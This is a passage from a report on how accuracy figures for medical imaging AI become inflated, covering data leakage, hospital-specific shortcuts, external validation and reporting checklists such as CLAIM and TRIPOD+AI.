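| MaxMIL | 75.8 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
| DSMIL | 79.7 | 86.2 | 91.6 |
| CLAM | 70.2 | 83.8 | 92.7 |
| ABMIL | 76.4 | 83.7 | 90.7 |

CLAM has the best single run but the second-lowest average. A team that published its best run of each method would rank CLAM first, and readers who reran CLAM would probably score about nine points lower. According to Mammadov and colleagues, papers in this field usually report a lead of one or two points over the next best method.

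They also tested a remedy. They trained ten copies of a model briefly, averaged the weights of the three most promising and continued training from there. For MaxMIL, this cut the standard deviation between runs from 4.3 points to 0.8, but one version of the method lowered TransMIL's average from 90.3 to 86.4.

### Nested cross-validation, step by step

A team with few patients cannot spare many for a test set, and the validation score of its best pipeline is inflated because the team chose the pipeline by that score. Nested cross-validation tests on every patient, but never uses a patient to choose the settings of the network tested on them. Calle and colleagues automated this method for deep networks.

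1. Divide the patients into *k* groups.
2. Set one group aside for testing.
3. Run an ordinary cross-validation on the remaining groups for every candidate setting, and pick the setting with the best average score.
4. Train a network with that setting on all the remaining groups, and test it once on the group set aside.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until every group has had its turn, then average the *k* test scores.

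A program has to make the choice in step 3, because a researcher who tunes by hand will remember what worked in the previous round. The procedure also takes a lot of computation, since step 3 alone requires 10 × 9 × 9 = 810 training runs with ten groups and nine candidate settings.

In one experiment, Calle and colleagues looked for enlarged hearts on chest X-rays, using four public datasets as the four groups. In the first round, the winning setting averaged 0.72 in the inner cross-validation and scored 0.79 on the held-out dataset. The other three rounds gave test scores of 0.71, 0.69 and 0.82. The four test scores averaged 0.75, but a paper with a single test set could have reported any one of them.

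Ordinary cross-validation already helps during tuning. Buturović (2026), in *On Cross-Validation for Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Learning Image Classifiers*, tried 50 settings on samples of 100 to 3,000 medical images and compared the best-scoring setting's validation AUC with its AUC on a large separate test set. With 100 chest X-rays, 20 of them used for validation, switching to five-fold cross-validation shrank the gap between the two AUCs by 0.116 on average, so the gap must have been at least that large before. With 3,000 images, the gap shrank by 0.012. Cross-validation took five times as much training and seldom produced a clearly better final network, so its main benefit was a more accurate estimate of performance.

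Nested cross-validation does not add patients, so with 40 patients the confidence interval is still at least as wide as the Wilson formula gives. It is probably wider, because the *k* networks share most of their training patients. In the depression experiment, leave-one-out scores from 20 people had a standard deviation of 15 points, compared with about 11 if the 20 results were independent.

It also doesn't fix several other errors. If a team divides slices instead of patients into groups, or oversamples before step 1, data will leak in every round. If all the patients come from one hospital, a shortcut that works there will work in every group.

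Calle and colleagues train a final network on all the data so that a hospital can install a single network. This leaves no patients to test it on. They expect it to outperform the average because it learns from more patients, which is reasonable if new patients resemble the old ones.

Finally, a researcher can look at the average score, change the design and run everything again. Varoquaux and Cheplygina call this "overfitting by observer" and cite a demonstration in which such adjustments produced better-than-chance cross-validation scores on random data.

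### How often papers show their margin of error

Most papers report no confidence interval. Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence intervals uncovered*, read all 221 segmentation papers from the 2023 meeting of MICCAI, a leading conference on medical image computing. Only one paper gave confidence intervals, and 54.8% gave no measure of variability. About a fifth gave a standard deviation, but most of these did not explain the calculation. In 83.3% of the papers, the team said its method outperformed the state of the art.

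To estimate the missing intervals, they used results from an earlier competition to work out how the standard deviation of the Dice coefficient depends on its average. They checked the estimates against 56 other competitions and then applied them to the 77 papers with enough information. The typical interval for the best method was 0.03 wide, while its typical lead over the second-best method was 0.01. In 64.9% of these papers, the second-best method's average lay inside the best method's interval.

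A small lead can be real despite that overlap, because both methods are tested on the same patients and may succeed and fail on the same ones. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) took this into account for 347 papers from the same conference, 126 on classification and 221 on segmentation. It estimated the probability that the winning method was no better than the runner-up, given the reported scores, the size of the test set and how closely two such methods usually agree.

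| | Classification papers | Segmentation papers |
|---|---|---|
| Typical test set | 500 images | 62 images |
| Typical lead | 0.01 in accuracy | 0.01 in Dice coefficient |
| Papers with a significance test | 13% | 10% |
| Chance of a false claim above 5% | 86% | 53% |
| Chance of a false claim above 30% | 58% | 25% |

The 86% figure is the share of classification papers in which the evidence left more than a one-in-twenty chance that the new method was no improvement. It does not mean that 86% of the claims are false. The papers did not report how closely the competing methods agreed, so Christodoulou and colleagues borrowed typical values from other datasets. The conclusion held when they used higher or lower values. The calculation covers only luck in the choice of test images, and accounting for luck in training and selection among pipelines would weaken the claims further.

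By one calculation, a team would need a test set of about 4,000 images, at least eight times the usual size, to support a lead of 0.01 in accuracy. A lead of 0.01 in the Dice coefficient would need about 600 images.

### How many test patients a study needs

A team can work out the size of its test set before it starts. For a proportion, the simple interval formula rearranges to

*n* = 4*z*² *p*(1 − *p*) / *w*²

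where *p* is the expected score and *w* is the full width of the interval that the team is willing to accept. For AUC, the Hanley-McNeil formula gives the answer by trial and error.

| Expected score | Width of the 95% interval | Test patients needed |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy 80% | 10 points | 246 |
| Accuracy 90% | 10 points | 139 |
| Accuracy 90% | 5 points | 554 |
| AUC 0.90 | 0.10 | 79 ill and 79 healthy |

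Halving the width of a confidence interval takes four times as many patients. In simulations by André and colleagues, an interval 10 points wide typically took about 250 cases for classification. Segmentation took about 50, because an outline gets a graded score while a diagnosis is only right or wrong. For an interval five points wide, balanced accuracy took about 1,000 cases and AUC took even more.

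Only ill patients count towards an estimate of sensitivity. If the expected sensitivity is 90%, an interval 10 points wide requires 139 ill patients. In the imaginary study of 1,000 patients from the start of this report, where a fifth of the test patients had a tumour, the test set would need about 700 patients. A screening clinic where 5% are ill would need to test 2,780 people. Cross-validation is attractive because all 200 or so tumours in the imaginary study could then count towards the test, giving an interval about eight points wide.

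Rare classes remain a problem even in a large cohort. When André and colleagues simulated test sets of 50 cases, every accuracy interval that failed badly came from a dataset with unequal classes. A better formula for the interval cannot make up for having too few patients. If a hospital has 12 patients with a rare tumour and the network detects the tumour in 11, the sensitivity is 92% and the Wilson interval runs from 65% to 99%.

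## Signals specific to one hospital and what happens elsewhere

A network can learn to recognise a scanner rather than a disease even if its training and test patients are separate, its preprocessing is run in the right order and its test set includes thousands of people. Suppose a hospital sends patients with a suspected tumour to its newer MRI machine, so that the new machine scans 80% of the patients with tumours and 20% of those without. A program that classified scans only by machine would have a sensitivity and a specificity of 80%. Splitting the data by patient would not reveal the problem, because the same pattern holds among the test patients. At a hospital with only one machine, the program's balanced accuracy would drop to 50%.

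Shortcuts of this kind can arise from ordinary hospital routine. For example, a pathology laboratory might change its stain in the same year that it starts collecting slides of a rare cancer. Merging data from different sources is the quickest way to create a shortcut. If a team adds healthy people from a public collection to its own patients, any difference between the two groups in camera, file format or age helps a model separate the ill from the healthy.

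According to *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis* (2021), most papers published early in the COVID-19 pandemic took their X-rays of people without the disease from a public collection of children aged one to five in Guangzhou. If the COVID-19 patients are adults, a network can separate the groups by body size. In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues found that COVID-19 networks were accurate on X-rays from sources in their training data and poor on X-rays from other sources. They attributed the gap to features such as the X-ray machine and the patient's position. DeGrave and colleagues came to a similar conclusion the same year.

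### Networks that recognise the hospital

The best-known early study is *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), which used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared on 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays but only 1.2% of the NIH ones. A model trained on X-rays from both had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from the same two places and 0.815 on patients in Indiana.

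Much of the AUC of 0.931 came from identifying the hospital. Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the pneumonia X-rays in the combined data and 20% of the others. A program that flagged every Mount Sinai X-ray would therefore have a sensitivity of 91%, a specificity of 80% and an AUC of about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 when they sorted the test X-rays by hospital alone. The pneumonia network could easily do the same, since a network trained to identify the hospital was right on more than 99.9% of the X-rays from each one. Tested on each hospital separately, the pneumonia network had an AUC of 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

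They then varied the imbalance on purpose. Each artificial cohort had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia frequency of 5%, but the cases were divided differently between the hospitals. When pneumonia was roughly ten times as frequent at one hospital as at the other, the internal score was higher than with the balanced cohort, but the score on the Indiana data was not.

Neural networks can also identify a hospital from its glass slides. Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, trained networks to identify which hospital had submitted each slide to TCGA, the public cancer archive. Across six cancers the AUC ranged from 0.964 to 0.998. Software that evens out stain colours lowered these figures but left the average above 0.85 for every cancer. Patients also differ between hospitals.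 Among the larger contributors of breast cancer slides, only two had a majority of patients whose disease got worse within three years, so a network could predict a bad outcome partly by recognising slides from those two hospitals.

Howard and colleagues measured the effect on scores by predicting 58 features of patients and tumours under two kinds of cross-validation. The ordinary kind spread each hospital's patients across the folds. The other kept all of a hospital's patients in one fold, and a program chose the grouping that best balanced the classes. The second method lowered the AUC by 0.069 on average and by up to 0.291. Of the 56 features that networks could predict under ordinary cross-validation, 20 were no longer predictable. Real differences between the hospitals' patients may account for part of the fall, but in a simulation on slides from a single hospital, an artificial stain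 was enough to reproduce the pattern, and colour correction did not remove it.

All of these measurements required data from several identified hospitals. With a private dataset from one hospital, researchers can't hold out a second hospital, but the data can still contain shortcuts. Zech and colleagues found that networks could also tell departments within Mount Sinai apart. The nearest equivalent to holding out a hospital is to hold out a scanner, a department or a year.

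### A benchmark that file headers nearly solve

*Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, the October 2026 audit by Vangala and colleagues, covers the public brain tumour collections in which they also traced shared patients. The most widely used collection, named after its compiler, Nickparvar, combines three older ones. One supplied the images without a tumour, and the other two supplied most of the tumour images.

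They first looked for duplicates by shrinking every image to 64 × 64 grey pixels and comparing each test image with every training image, counting a correlation of 0.98 or more as a match. In Nickparvar, 460 of the 1,600 test images (28.8%) had a match in the training set. In an older collection, SARTAJ, 259 of 394 did (65.7%), and 88 of those were identical files. In the control, a collection of children's chest X-rays, no test image had a match. A common image fingerprinting method wrongly flagged 93% of the control's test images as duplicates.

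They then used a simple decision-tree program to diagnose brain tumours from only the properties of each image file, such as its pixel dimensions, file size and compression settings. They trained and tested it on the same images as the networks.

| Program | Balanced accuracy, tumour or no tumour |
|---|---|
| Best network (ConvNeXt-T) | 0.989 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.967 |
| File properties plus overall brightness | 0.966 |
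| ResNet-18 | 0.965 |
| File properties alone | 0.959 |
| Small custom network | 0.830 |

The networks did not receive these file properties, because the software decoded and resized every image first. But the probe shows how closely an image's source correlates with the diagnosis, and a network could detect the source from traces in the pixels, such as blur from resizing or a typical framing of the head. On the harder task of telling three tumour types and healthy brains apart, file properties alone scored 0.652 and the best network scored 0.950, so the networks probably did learn something about tumours. For tumour against no tumour, the test cannot show whether a network detects tumours or image sources.

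Vangala and colleagues trained nine kinds of network three times each and scored them with and without the 460 duplicates. On the four-way task, average balanced accuracy was 0.009 higher without the duplicates. The best network scored 0.950 both times, and the weakest rose from 0.589 to 0.622.

Removing the duplicates shows only whether they were easier than the other 1,140 test images, which have the benchmark's other faults. Nearly all the test images that could be traced to a patient had another slice from that patient in the training set, and an image's source still correlated with its diagnosis. A network that classifies images by source will be as accurate on the other images as on the duplicates, so removing the duplicates hardly changes its score. A team that ran only this experiment might therefore wrongly conclude that its benchmark was sound.

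It is less clear why exact copies gave no advantage. Training lasted only 12 passes through the data, with random changes to the images, which left little opportunity to memorise them. The duplicates may also have been harder than average. Vangala and colleagues tried to check this with two general-purpose models that had never trained on these collections, but dropped the attempt because one was 3.5 points more accurate on the duplicates and the other was 10.1 points less accurate.

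### The header-only baseline as a check

Any team can repeat the file-property test in minutes on an ordinary computer, and a hospital can add details from its own records, such as scanner model, department and year. The program must use the same training patients and the same test patients as the network. If its accuracy is close to the network's, the published figure is weak evidence that the network recognises the disease.

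In the chest X-ray control, file properties gave a balanced accuracy of 0.992 in cross-validation within the training images, but only 0.496 on the official test images, which is no better than guessing. A team that cross-validated within the training images could therefore have published an accuracy inflated by this shortcut.

A score near chance rules out only the properties the program was given. It would miss text or position markers on the X-ray film. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (2024) describes a network that learned to detect whether patients were lying down, since people too ill to stand are more likely to have the disease. A network trained to predict the scanner or department from the image can detect more of these signals, but it too shows only that the information is present.

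A doctor may choose a portable X-ray machine because the patient seems very ill. The choice is therefore real information about the patient, and software that detects it can score well. But the doctor already has that information, so repeating it adds nothing to the diagnosis.

### How often scores fall on outside patients

External validation can reveal that a model relies on a shortcut that raised its score on an internal test. Radiology Business' *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises* summarises a 2022 review by Alice Yu and colleagues of 86 deep learning algorithms for radiology. Performance was lower on outside data for 70 of them, and for 21 it fell by at least 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. Neither the size of the development data nor the number of hospitals it came from made a statistically significant difference. *Radiology artificial intelligence*,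 another 2022 review, identified 77 studies that allowed a comparison of internal and external performance. Performance fell by 6% on average, with individual results ranging from a 4% gain to a 44% loss.

Evidence from 2026 is more mixed. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* (Pinto Neto and Pinho, 2026) examined 264 studies with a median reported accuracy of 95.3%. Only 20 had tested a model on an independent dataset, and ten of those gave comparable figures.

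| Data | Measure | Internal | Outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRI | Accuracy | 96.4% | 98.2% |
| MRI | Accuracy | 96% | 67% |
| Several types combined | Accuracy | 97.5% | 96.2% and 95.8% |
| EEG | Accuracy | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| EEG | Accuracy | 99.4% | 95.3% |
| EEG | Accuracy | 92.5% | 90.2% |
| Voice | AUC | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| Voice | AUC | 0.89 | 0.77 to 0.82 |
| Body fluids | AUC | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Handwriting | Balanced accuracy | about 82% | about 38% to 65% |

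Eight scores fell, three of them by less than five points. The MRI model that dropped to 67% was tested on only 40 outside scans, which gives a Wilson interval of about 52% to 80%, still far below 96%. The handwriting model was tested on languages missing from its training data, and in at least one it did worse than guessing. Some of the successful outside tests were small, with as few as 42 or 73 scans, so their results are uncertain too.

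Results for heart-sound models depend heavily on which outside dataset is used. Kutlu and Çolak (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Generalization in Phonocardiogram Murmur Classification*, trained eleven kinds of model on recordings from 753 children and tested them unchanged on two public datasets. PhysioNet 2016 combines recordings, mostly of adults, that several groups made with different equipment. Yaseen 2018 has 1,000 clean recordings of healthy hearts and four valve diseases. The table gives the AUC of two of their networks. They trained the second version of each without the 131 recordings in which the expert could not say whether there was a murmur.

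| Network and training data | Internal | PhysioNet | Yaseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-BiLSTM, all recordings | 0.903 | 0.727 | 0.806 |
| CNN-BiLSTM, doubtful ones left out | 0.965 | 0.662 | 0.483 |
| PCG-MambaConformer, all recordings | 0.862 | 0.601 | 0.985 |
| PCG-MambaConformer, doubtful ones left out | 0.948 | 0.447 | 0.893 |

No model scored above 0.738 on PhysioNet. Leaving out the ambiguous recordings raised both internal scores and lowered all four outside ones, so a team that cleaned its data this way would publish a higher score for a model that performs worse on outside data. Kutlu and Çolak suggest that training on the ambiguous recordings had helped the networks cope with noise.

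Two reviews of cancer imaging found little or no average loss of accuracy in external tests. *Imaging-Based AI for Predicting Pathological Complete Response in Esophageal Cancer* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) pooled results for models that predict from scans whether treatment before surgery has cleared an oesophageal tumour. The AUC was 0.86 in 27 internal test sets and 0.84 in 16 external ones. However, a new study's true sensitivity would probably fall between 0.57 and 0.89 in an internal test and between 0.34 and 0.93 in an external one, so performance at an outside hospital is much harder to predict. All but one of the 33 studies came from China, and the review counted patients from a later period as external, so some may have come from the original hospital.

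*Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma* (Bravo-Gonzalez, Dominguez-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) describes three models for this eye cancer that were tested on outside data. From internal to outside data, their AUCs went from 0.864 to 0.931, from 0.885 to 0.880 and from 0.849 to 0.861. The second model's sensitivity fell from 100% internally to 80% on its 53 outside images. Two of the models used measurements or clinical findings, such as tumour height and fluid under the retina, and the third outlined the tumour and then classified it by features such as size and brightness, so none was a deep network making the diagnosis from raw pixels. Models like these have fewer ways to learn a camera's image style, which may be why their AUCs held up on outside data.

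Averages across studies also hide drops in accuracy within individual studies. Wang and colleagues found a pooled sensitivity of 0.92 in lupus studies with only internal tests and 0.90 in those with external tests, and *Performance and Clinical Utility of Deep Learning* found no significant difference for macular degeneration, a retinal disease. These reviews compared different models tested on different patients, whereas Yu and colleagues compared each algorithm's internal and external results. Selective publication probably matters too, because a team whose model fails elsewhere has less reason to publish the external test. In the macular degeneration review, pooled sensitivity was 0.89 in eight studies with private data and 0.92 in five with public data. Private data were therefore not associated with higher sensitivity there, though 13 studies could easily be too few to detect a difference.

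### Working out why a score fell

Accuracy can fall at a second hospital because the network relied on a shortcut, the new patients are harder to diagnose, the second hospital processes its scans differently, or the originally reported accuracy was too high. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* (2022) warns that comparing the distributions of the two datasets is not enough to find the cause. A few experiments are more helpful for finding it.

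The best way to check whether a network's reported accuracy was inflated is to test it on new patients from the original hospital. If it also does worse on the next year's patients, with the same scanners and doctors, the likely causes are leakage, a lucky test set or the choice of the best of many pipelines. When the dataset is private, only the original team can run this test. It is worth doing first because the other explanations for lower accuracy elsewhere depend on the original figure being right.

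Differences in processing are the easiest to rule out, because the second hospital can run its raw scans through the original pipeline and see whether the score recovers. One dementia network described earlier lost more than a tenth of its AUC when its scans skipped some of the steps used in training. Kutlu and Çolak used the same pipeline for all their heart recordings, so differences in filtering or rescaling cannot explain their results, though differences in microphones might.

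The AUC shows whether poor accuracy comes from the cutoff. At a cutoff of 0.5, one of the heart sound networks detected 0.4% of the abnormal Yaseen recordings. With a cutoff chosen to suit that dataset, it detected 81.9% and correctly classified 98.5% of the normal ones. The network had ranked the recordings well, so a small labelled sample from the new site might have been enough to correct the cutoff. On PhysioNet, the best possible cutoff raised balanced accuracy by only 0.022 on average, so the models had trouble telling normal and abnormal recordings apart at any cutoff.

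Researchers can train a second network at the new hospital to tell whether the first does worse there because the patients are harder to diagnose or because it fails to transfer. Zech and colleagues did this in both directions.

| Tested on patients from | Network trained at the NIH | Network trained at Mount Sinai |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.717 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.695 | 0.802 |
| Indiana | 0.725 | 0.756 |

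The Mount Sinai network's score fell by 0.085 at the NIH. A network trained on NIH patients scored only 0.750 there, which suggests that about 0.05 of the drop came from harder cases or poorer labels and about 0.03 from something the Mount Sinai network had learned that did not carry over. The NIH network's score fell by 0.055 at Mount Sinai. The local network scored 0.802 there, which shows that the cases were not especially hard, so the NIH network's drop was a failure to transfer. The split between 0.05 and 0.03 is rough, because the NIH had few pneumonia cases to learn from and a better local network may be possible.

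In the same experiment, heart-sound models trained on PhysioNet had AUCs of 0.677 and 0.612 on children, just as bad as the results of training on children and testing on PhysioNet. The poor PhysioNet results therefore can't be explained simply by training on children and testing on adults. Part of the problem is probably the labels. In PhysioNet, "abnormal" means a confirmed heart condition, including coronary artery disease, which often causes no murmur, so even a perfect murmur detector would miss those patients.

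If none of these checks explains a fall in performance, a shortcut is the most likely explanation. Researchers can look for one with the header-only baseline, or by scoring the network separately within each scanner, department or hospital, where the shortcut cannot help. The drop from 0.931 on pooled X-rays to 0.805 and 0.733 within each hospital revealed the problem without the Indiana data.

### When the outside test is misleading

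A dataset used for external validation may contain images from the training data. Nickparvar was built partly from SARTAJ and contains 82.9% of SARTAJ's images, so a paper that trains on one and reports external validation on the other is mostly testing on images the network has seen. Vangala and colleagues removed the overlap and treated the remaining 559 images as external. Their nine networks scored 0.030 lower on these images, on average, than on the official test. But the 559 images come from the same collection as about 2,700 images in Nickparvar, so they may still share patients, scanners and file history with the training data.

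An easy cohort has a similar effect. PCG-MambaConformer's AUC was 0.985 on Yaseen and 0.862 internally, a difference Kutlu and Çolak attribute to Yaseen's clean recordings, which were compiled from online and textbook sources. The largest rise Yu and colleagues found was on a public set of breast ultrasound images with very straightforward examples. They add that text printed on outside images can give away the diagnosis. Nearly all the Parkinson's studies compared people already diagnosed with people who had no diagnosis, so even a model that works at both hospitals has been tested on a simpler question than a neurologist faces.

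Choosing the test site gives a team another chance to select a good result. Suppose a network's AUC varies across hospitals around an average of 0.80, with a standard deviation of 0.05. A team that tries four hospitals and reports the best will publish about 0.85 on average, and readers will see one successful external validation. Reviews can add to this bias. In their review, Li and colleagues took the model with the highest internal or external AUC when a paper had tested several. Choosing a model by its external AUC turns the external data into a validation set for model selection. When they instead used the first model reported in each paper, average performance was modestly lower.

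An outside test can also be too small to detect a drop in performance. Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so the 95% interval for the NIH network's AUC there ran from 0.644 to 0.807. The network did about as well in Indiana as on NIH data, but this result is also compatible with a drop of 0.10 in AUC.

### Whether a model has to work everywhere

Researchers disagree about how much a drop in accuracy at other hospitals should count against a model. Futoma and colleagues argued in *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning in health care* (2020) that a model can be useful in one hospital without working in all of them, and that researchers should ask when, how and why it works. On this view, a hospital should test a model on its own patients before using it, and a good result at another hospital is not required and does not replace that test.

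Some evidence supports building models locally as well as testing them locally. In *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* (2026), a study of models that predict outcomes in intensive care, simple models trained only on a hospital's own data often beat complex ones trained elsewhere. The simpler models also transferred better between hospitals. These results may not apply to deep networks that read scans, because those networks need far more examples than many hospitals have.

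The argument for requiring a network to work at many hospitals is that scanners and stains differ between them while the disease stays much the same, so a network that works at ten varied sites has probably learned the disease. A network that works at only one may depend on local equipment or practices that will change when the hospital buys a new machine or moves a department. A model meant for one hospital therefore has to be tested repeatedly. Each test may need thousands of patients at a screening clinic, and there may never be enough patients to test a model for a rare disease.

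The two sides are partly answering different questions. A paper that says deep learning can detect a disease on MRI makes a general claim, and failure at a second hospital is evidence against it. A hospital deciding whether to trust a product needs to test it locally, however it performed elsewhere. Most papers on private data make general claims but support them with evidence suited to local decisions.

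Accepting success at one hospital as sufficient also makes accuracy figures from private data harder to check. Outsiders cannot rerun the original test, so often they can only try the method on their own patients. If a poor result there no longer counts against the paper, they cannot challenge the figure, and the burden of proof falls on the hospital that holds the data.

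## Reporting standards and whether they change practice

When patient data are private, readers depend on the team's description of them. A reporting checklist sets out the facts that a certain type of paper should contain, such as how many patients the team excluded and how it divided the rest. Authors fill it in when they submit a paper, usually giving the page number for each fact. A risk-of-bias tool is a set of questions that readers use to judge whether a paper's methods could have raised or lowered its reported score.

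How fully a paper reports its methods is separate from how sound they are. If a team puts MRI slices from the same patient in both its training and test sets and says so, the paper meets the checklist item on dividing the data, but a reader using a risk-of-bias tool should rate its accuracy as untrustworthy. If another team keeps each patient's slices together but doesn't mention it, its accuracy may be right, but the paper fails the checklist item and readers can't rate the risk.

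Researchers sometimes confuse reporting checklists with tools for appraising quality. Tejani and colleagues note that some reviewers have used the CLAIM checklist to score papers, although it was not designed for scoring. Collins and colleagues likewise state that TRIPOD+AI is not a tool for appraising quality, and refer readers to PROBAST for that.

### The main instruments

Most of the reporting guidelines come from panels of experts. For TRIPOD+AI, Collins and colleagues ran a Delphi survey, in which people rate proposed items anonymously, see how the others voted and then rate the items again. The second round had 200 respondents, and 28 people later met online to settle 17 remaining items. The 2024 update of CLAIM came from a similar survey, completed by 72 doctors, AI scientists, journal editors and statisticians. STARD-AI is more recent, published on 15 September 2025 according to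 the EQUATOR Network's library entry, *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (2025).

In the table below, CONSORT-AI is for randomised trials of a finished system, and TRIPOD-Code will cover the code behind a prediction model. Neither is for papers that report a model's accuracy. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026), CONSORT-AI's extra items cover matters such as the version of the algorithm, how the trial handled input data and how people worked with the system. *Protocol for development of a reporting guideline (TRIPOD-Code) for code repositories*, by Pollard, Sounack and colleagues (2026), describes TRIPOD-Code as a planned extension of TRIPOD. *PROBAST+AI*, by Moons, Damen and colleagues (2025), covers the risk-of-bias tool in the table.

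| Instrument | For | Published | Size | Lead authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIM | AI in medical imaging | 2020, updated 2024 | 44 items | Tejani, Klontzas, Gatti |
| TRIPOD+AI | Prediction models | April 2024 | 27 items, 52 with sub-items | Collins, Moons |
| STARD-AI | Diagnostic accuracy | September 2025 | 40 items | Sounderajah, Guni |
| CONSORT-AI | Randomised trials | 2020 | 14 items added to the standard trial checklist | Liu, Cruz Rivera |
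| REFORMS | Machine learning in any science | 2024 | 32 questions | Kapoor, Narayanan |
| PROBAST+AI | Risk of bias in prediction models | March 2025 | 16 questions on development, 18 on evaluation | Moons, Damen |
| TRIPOD-Code | Code for prediction models | In preparation | Not settled | Pollard, Sounack |

TRIPOD+AI replaces a 2015 version written mainly for regression, the older statistical approach to prediction, and Collins and colleagues tell authors to stop using the old one. REFORMS comes from 19 researchers in several sciences, led by the two who compiled the count of leakage across fields, and includes a section on leakage.

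PROBAST+AI replaces a 2019 tool with 20 questions. Its questions cover four domains: participants and data sources, predictors, outcome, and analysis. The analysis domain includes sample size, validation method and risk of leakage, according to *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care*. Users can answer each question with yes, probably yes, probably no, no, no information or not applicable, and then rate each domain's risk. *Perinatal Mental Health Detection and Prediction Using Mobile Sensing Data*, a review that used the tool, explains that the overall risk is low only if every domain is low, and that a single high-risk domain makes it high. A study with carefully chosen patients and excellent labels is therefore still at high risk if data leaked between its training and test sets.

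Diagnostic accuracy studies have their own risk-of-bias tools, the QUADAS family. According to *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging* (2026), a user of the latest version, QUADAS-3, may need to judge several estimates from one study separately, for example when they come from different settings. A companion tool, QUADAS-C, is for claims that a model outperforms another model or a doctor. Its questions include whether both were tested on the same patients.

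Risk-of-bias tools need reasonably complete reporting. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia*, a 2026 review, used the 2019 version of PROBAST instead of the new one because many of the papers it covered did not report leakage safeguards, tuning or thresholds. The reviewers expected the new questions to measure missing information more than bias.

### Which items cover which faults

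The next table shows which items in the three checklists for accuracy studies correspond to each way a score can mislead. The STARD-AI item numbers come from a completed copy of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*. "Partly" means a paper could meet the item without revealing the fault.

| What readers need to know | CLAIM (2024) | TRIPOD+AI | STARD-AI |
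|---|---|---|---|
| Whether patients overlap between training and test sets | 20 | 12a, partly | 15b, partly |
| The preprocessing steps | 9, 10 | 7, 12b, 13 | 14 |
| Whether preprocessing came before the split | 9, partly | 12c and 13, partly | 14, partly |
| Which patients and images the team excluded | 8, 35 | 6b, 11, 20a | 7, 19, 20, 24 |
| Case mix | 36 | 20b, 20c | 25, 26a, 26b, 28 |
| How the team chose the cutoff | No specific item | 15 | 15c |
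| How the team chose the final model | 26 | 12c | 15b, partly |
| Why the test set has the size it has | 21 | 10 | 22 |
| Confidence intervals | 29, 37, 38 | 23a | 31 |
| Results on external data | 33 | 16 and 20c, partly | 15b, 29 |
| Access to data and code | 7, 43 | 18e, 18f, 22 | 40a |

Only CLAIM has an item on the level at which data are split. According to the explanation of that item, item 20, images of one patient should generally not appear in more than one set, and item 2 requires the abstract to state the level too. TRIPOD+AI defines test data as having no participants in common with the training data, but its item 12a only requires authors to describe how they used the data and whether they partitioned them. A paper could meet item 12a by stating, as the 2018 breast MRI paper did, that the team kept 20% of the data for testing, without making clear whether that meant patients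 or slices.

None of the three checklists has an item on whether preprocessing came before or after the split. Item 13 of TRIPOD+AI comes closest, since authors use it to explain why and how they handled class imbalance. A careful answer would show that a team had oversampled before the split, but "we balanced the classes with SMOTE" would not. This omission is serious because oversampling before the split raised the AUC by as much as 0.49 in the preterm birth studies. REFORMS and PROBAST+AI both cover leakage directly, but researchers would not normally fill in either one for an imaging paper.

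STARD-AI is the strongest of the three on exclusions and case mix. Item 7 covers the criteria for excluding patients and the criteria for excluding data, in the order the team applied them. Item 19 covers indeterminate results, such as eye photographs that the software rejects. Items 26a and 26b cover the severity of disease in patients who have it and the other diagnoses in those who don't. Readers need these details to spot a comparison of severe cases with healthy volunteers.

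External testing remains optional in all of these reporting standards. Under CLAIM, teams without external data should note and justify its absence. The TRIPOD+AI items only require authors to describe how the development and evaluation data differ.

### How much papers leave out

*Adherence to the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (2025) combines 35 reviews that checked AI papers against the 42-item 2020 version of CLAIM. Among the 421 papers with item-by-item results, the median paper reported 68% of the items that applied to it. Each of 11 items was missing from at least half of the papers. These items include how the team chose its sample size, how many cases it excluded at each step, the make-up of each data partition, and the precision of the accuracy estimates. Readers need these details to judge how much chance and case mix affected the reported accuracy.

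Reviewers marked the item on the level of the split "not applicable" for at least half of the papers, although any study that divides its data must do so at some level. A reviewer might reasonably skip the item when each patient has a single image, but that is unlikely to explain so many cases. The ratings may be unreliable, because only 3 of the 28 reviews with several readers measured how well the readers agreed.

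Papers published after the checklist appeared in March 2020 met a larger share of the applicable items than earlier papers (p = 0.004). However, the number of items they reported was not significantly higher, so part of the gain may come from reviewers marking more items as not applicable. Compliance did not rise between 2020 and 2024, though it should have if authors were gradually adopting the checklist. Descriptions of preprocessing became somewhat less common over the same period.

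*AI in radiological imaging of soft-tissue and bone tumours*, a 2025 review, assessed 325 papers against the CLAIM reporting criteria. On average, the papers met 98% of the criteria for the title and abstract, 70% of those for the introduction and only 52% of those for the methods, the section another team would have to follow to repeat the work.

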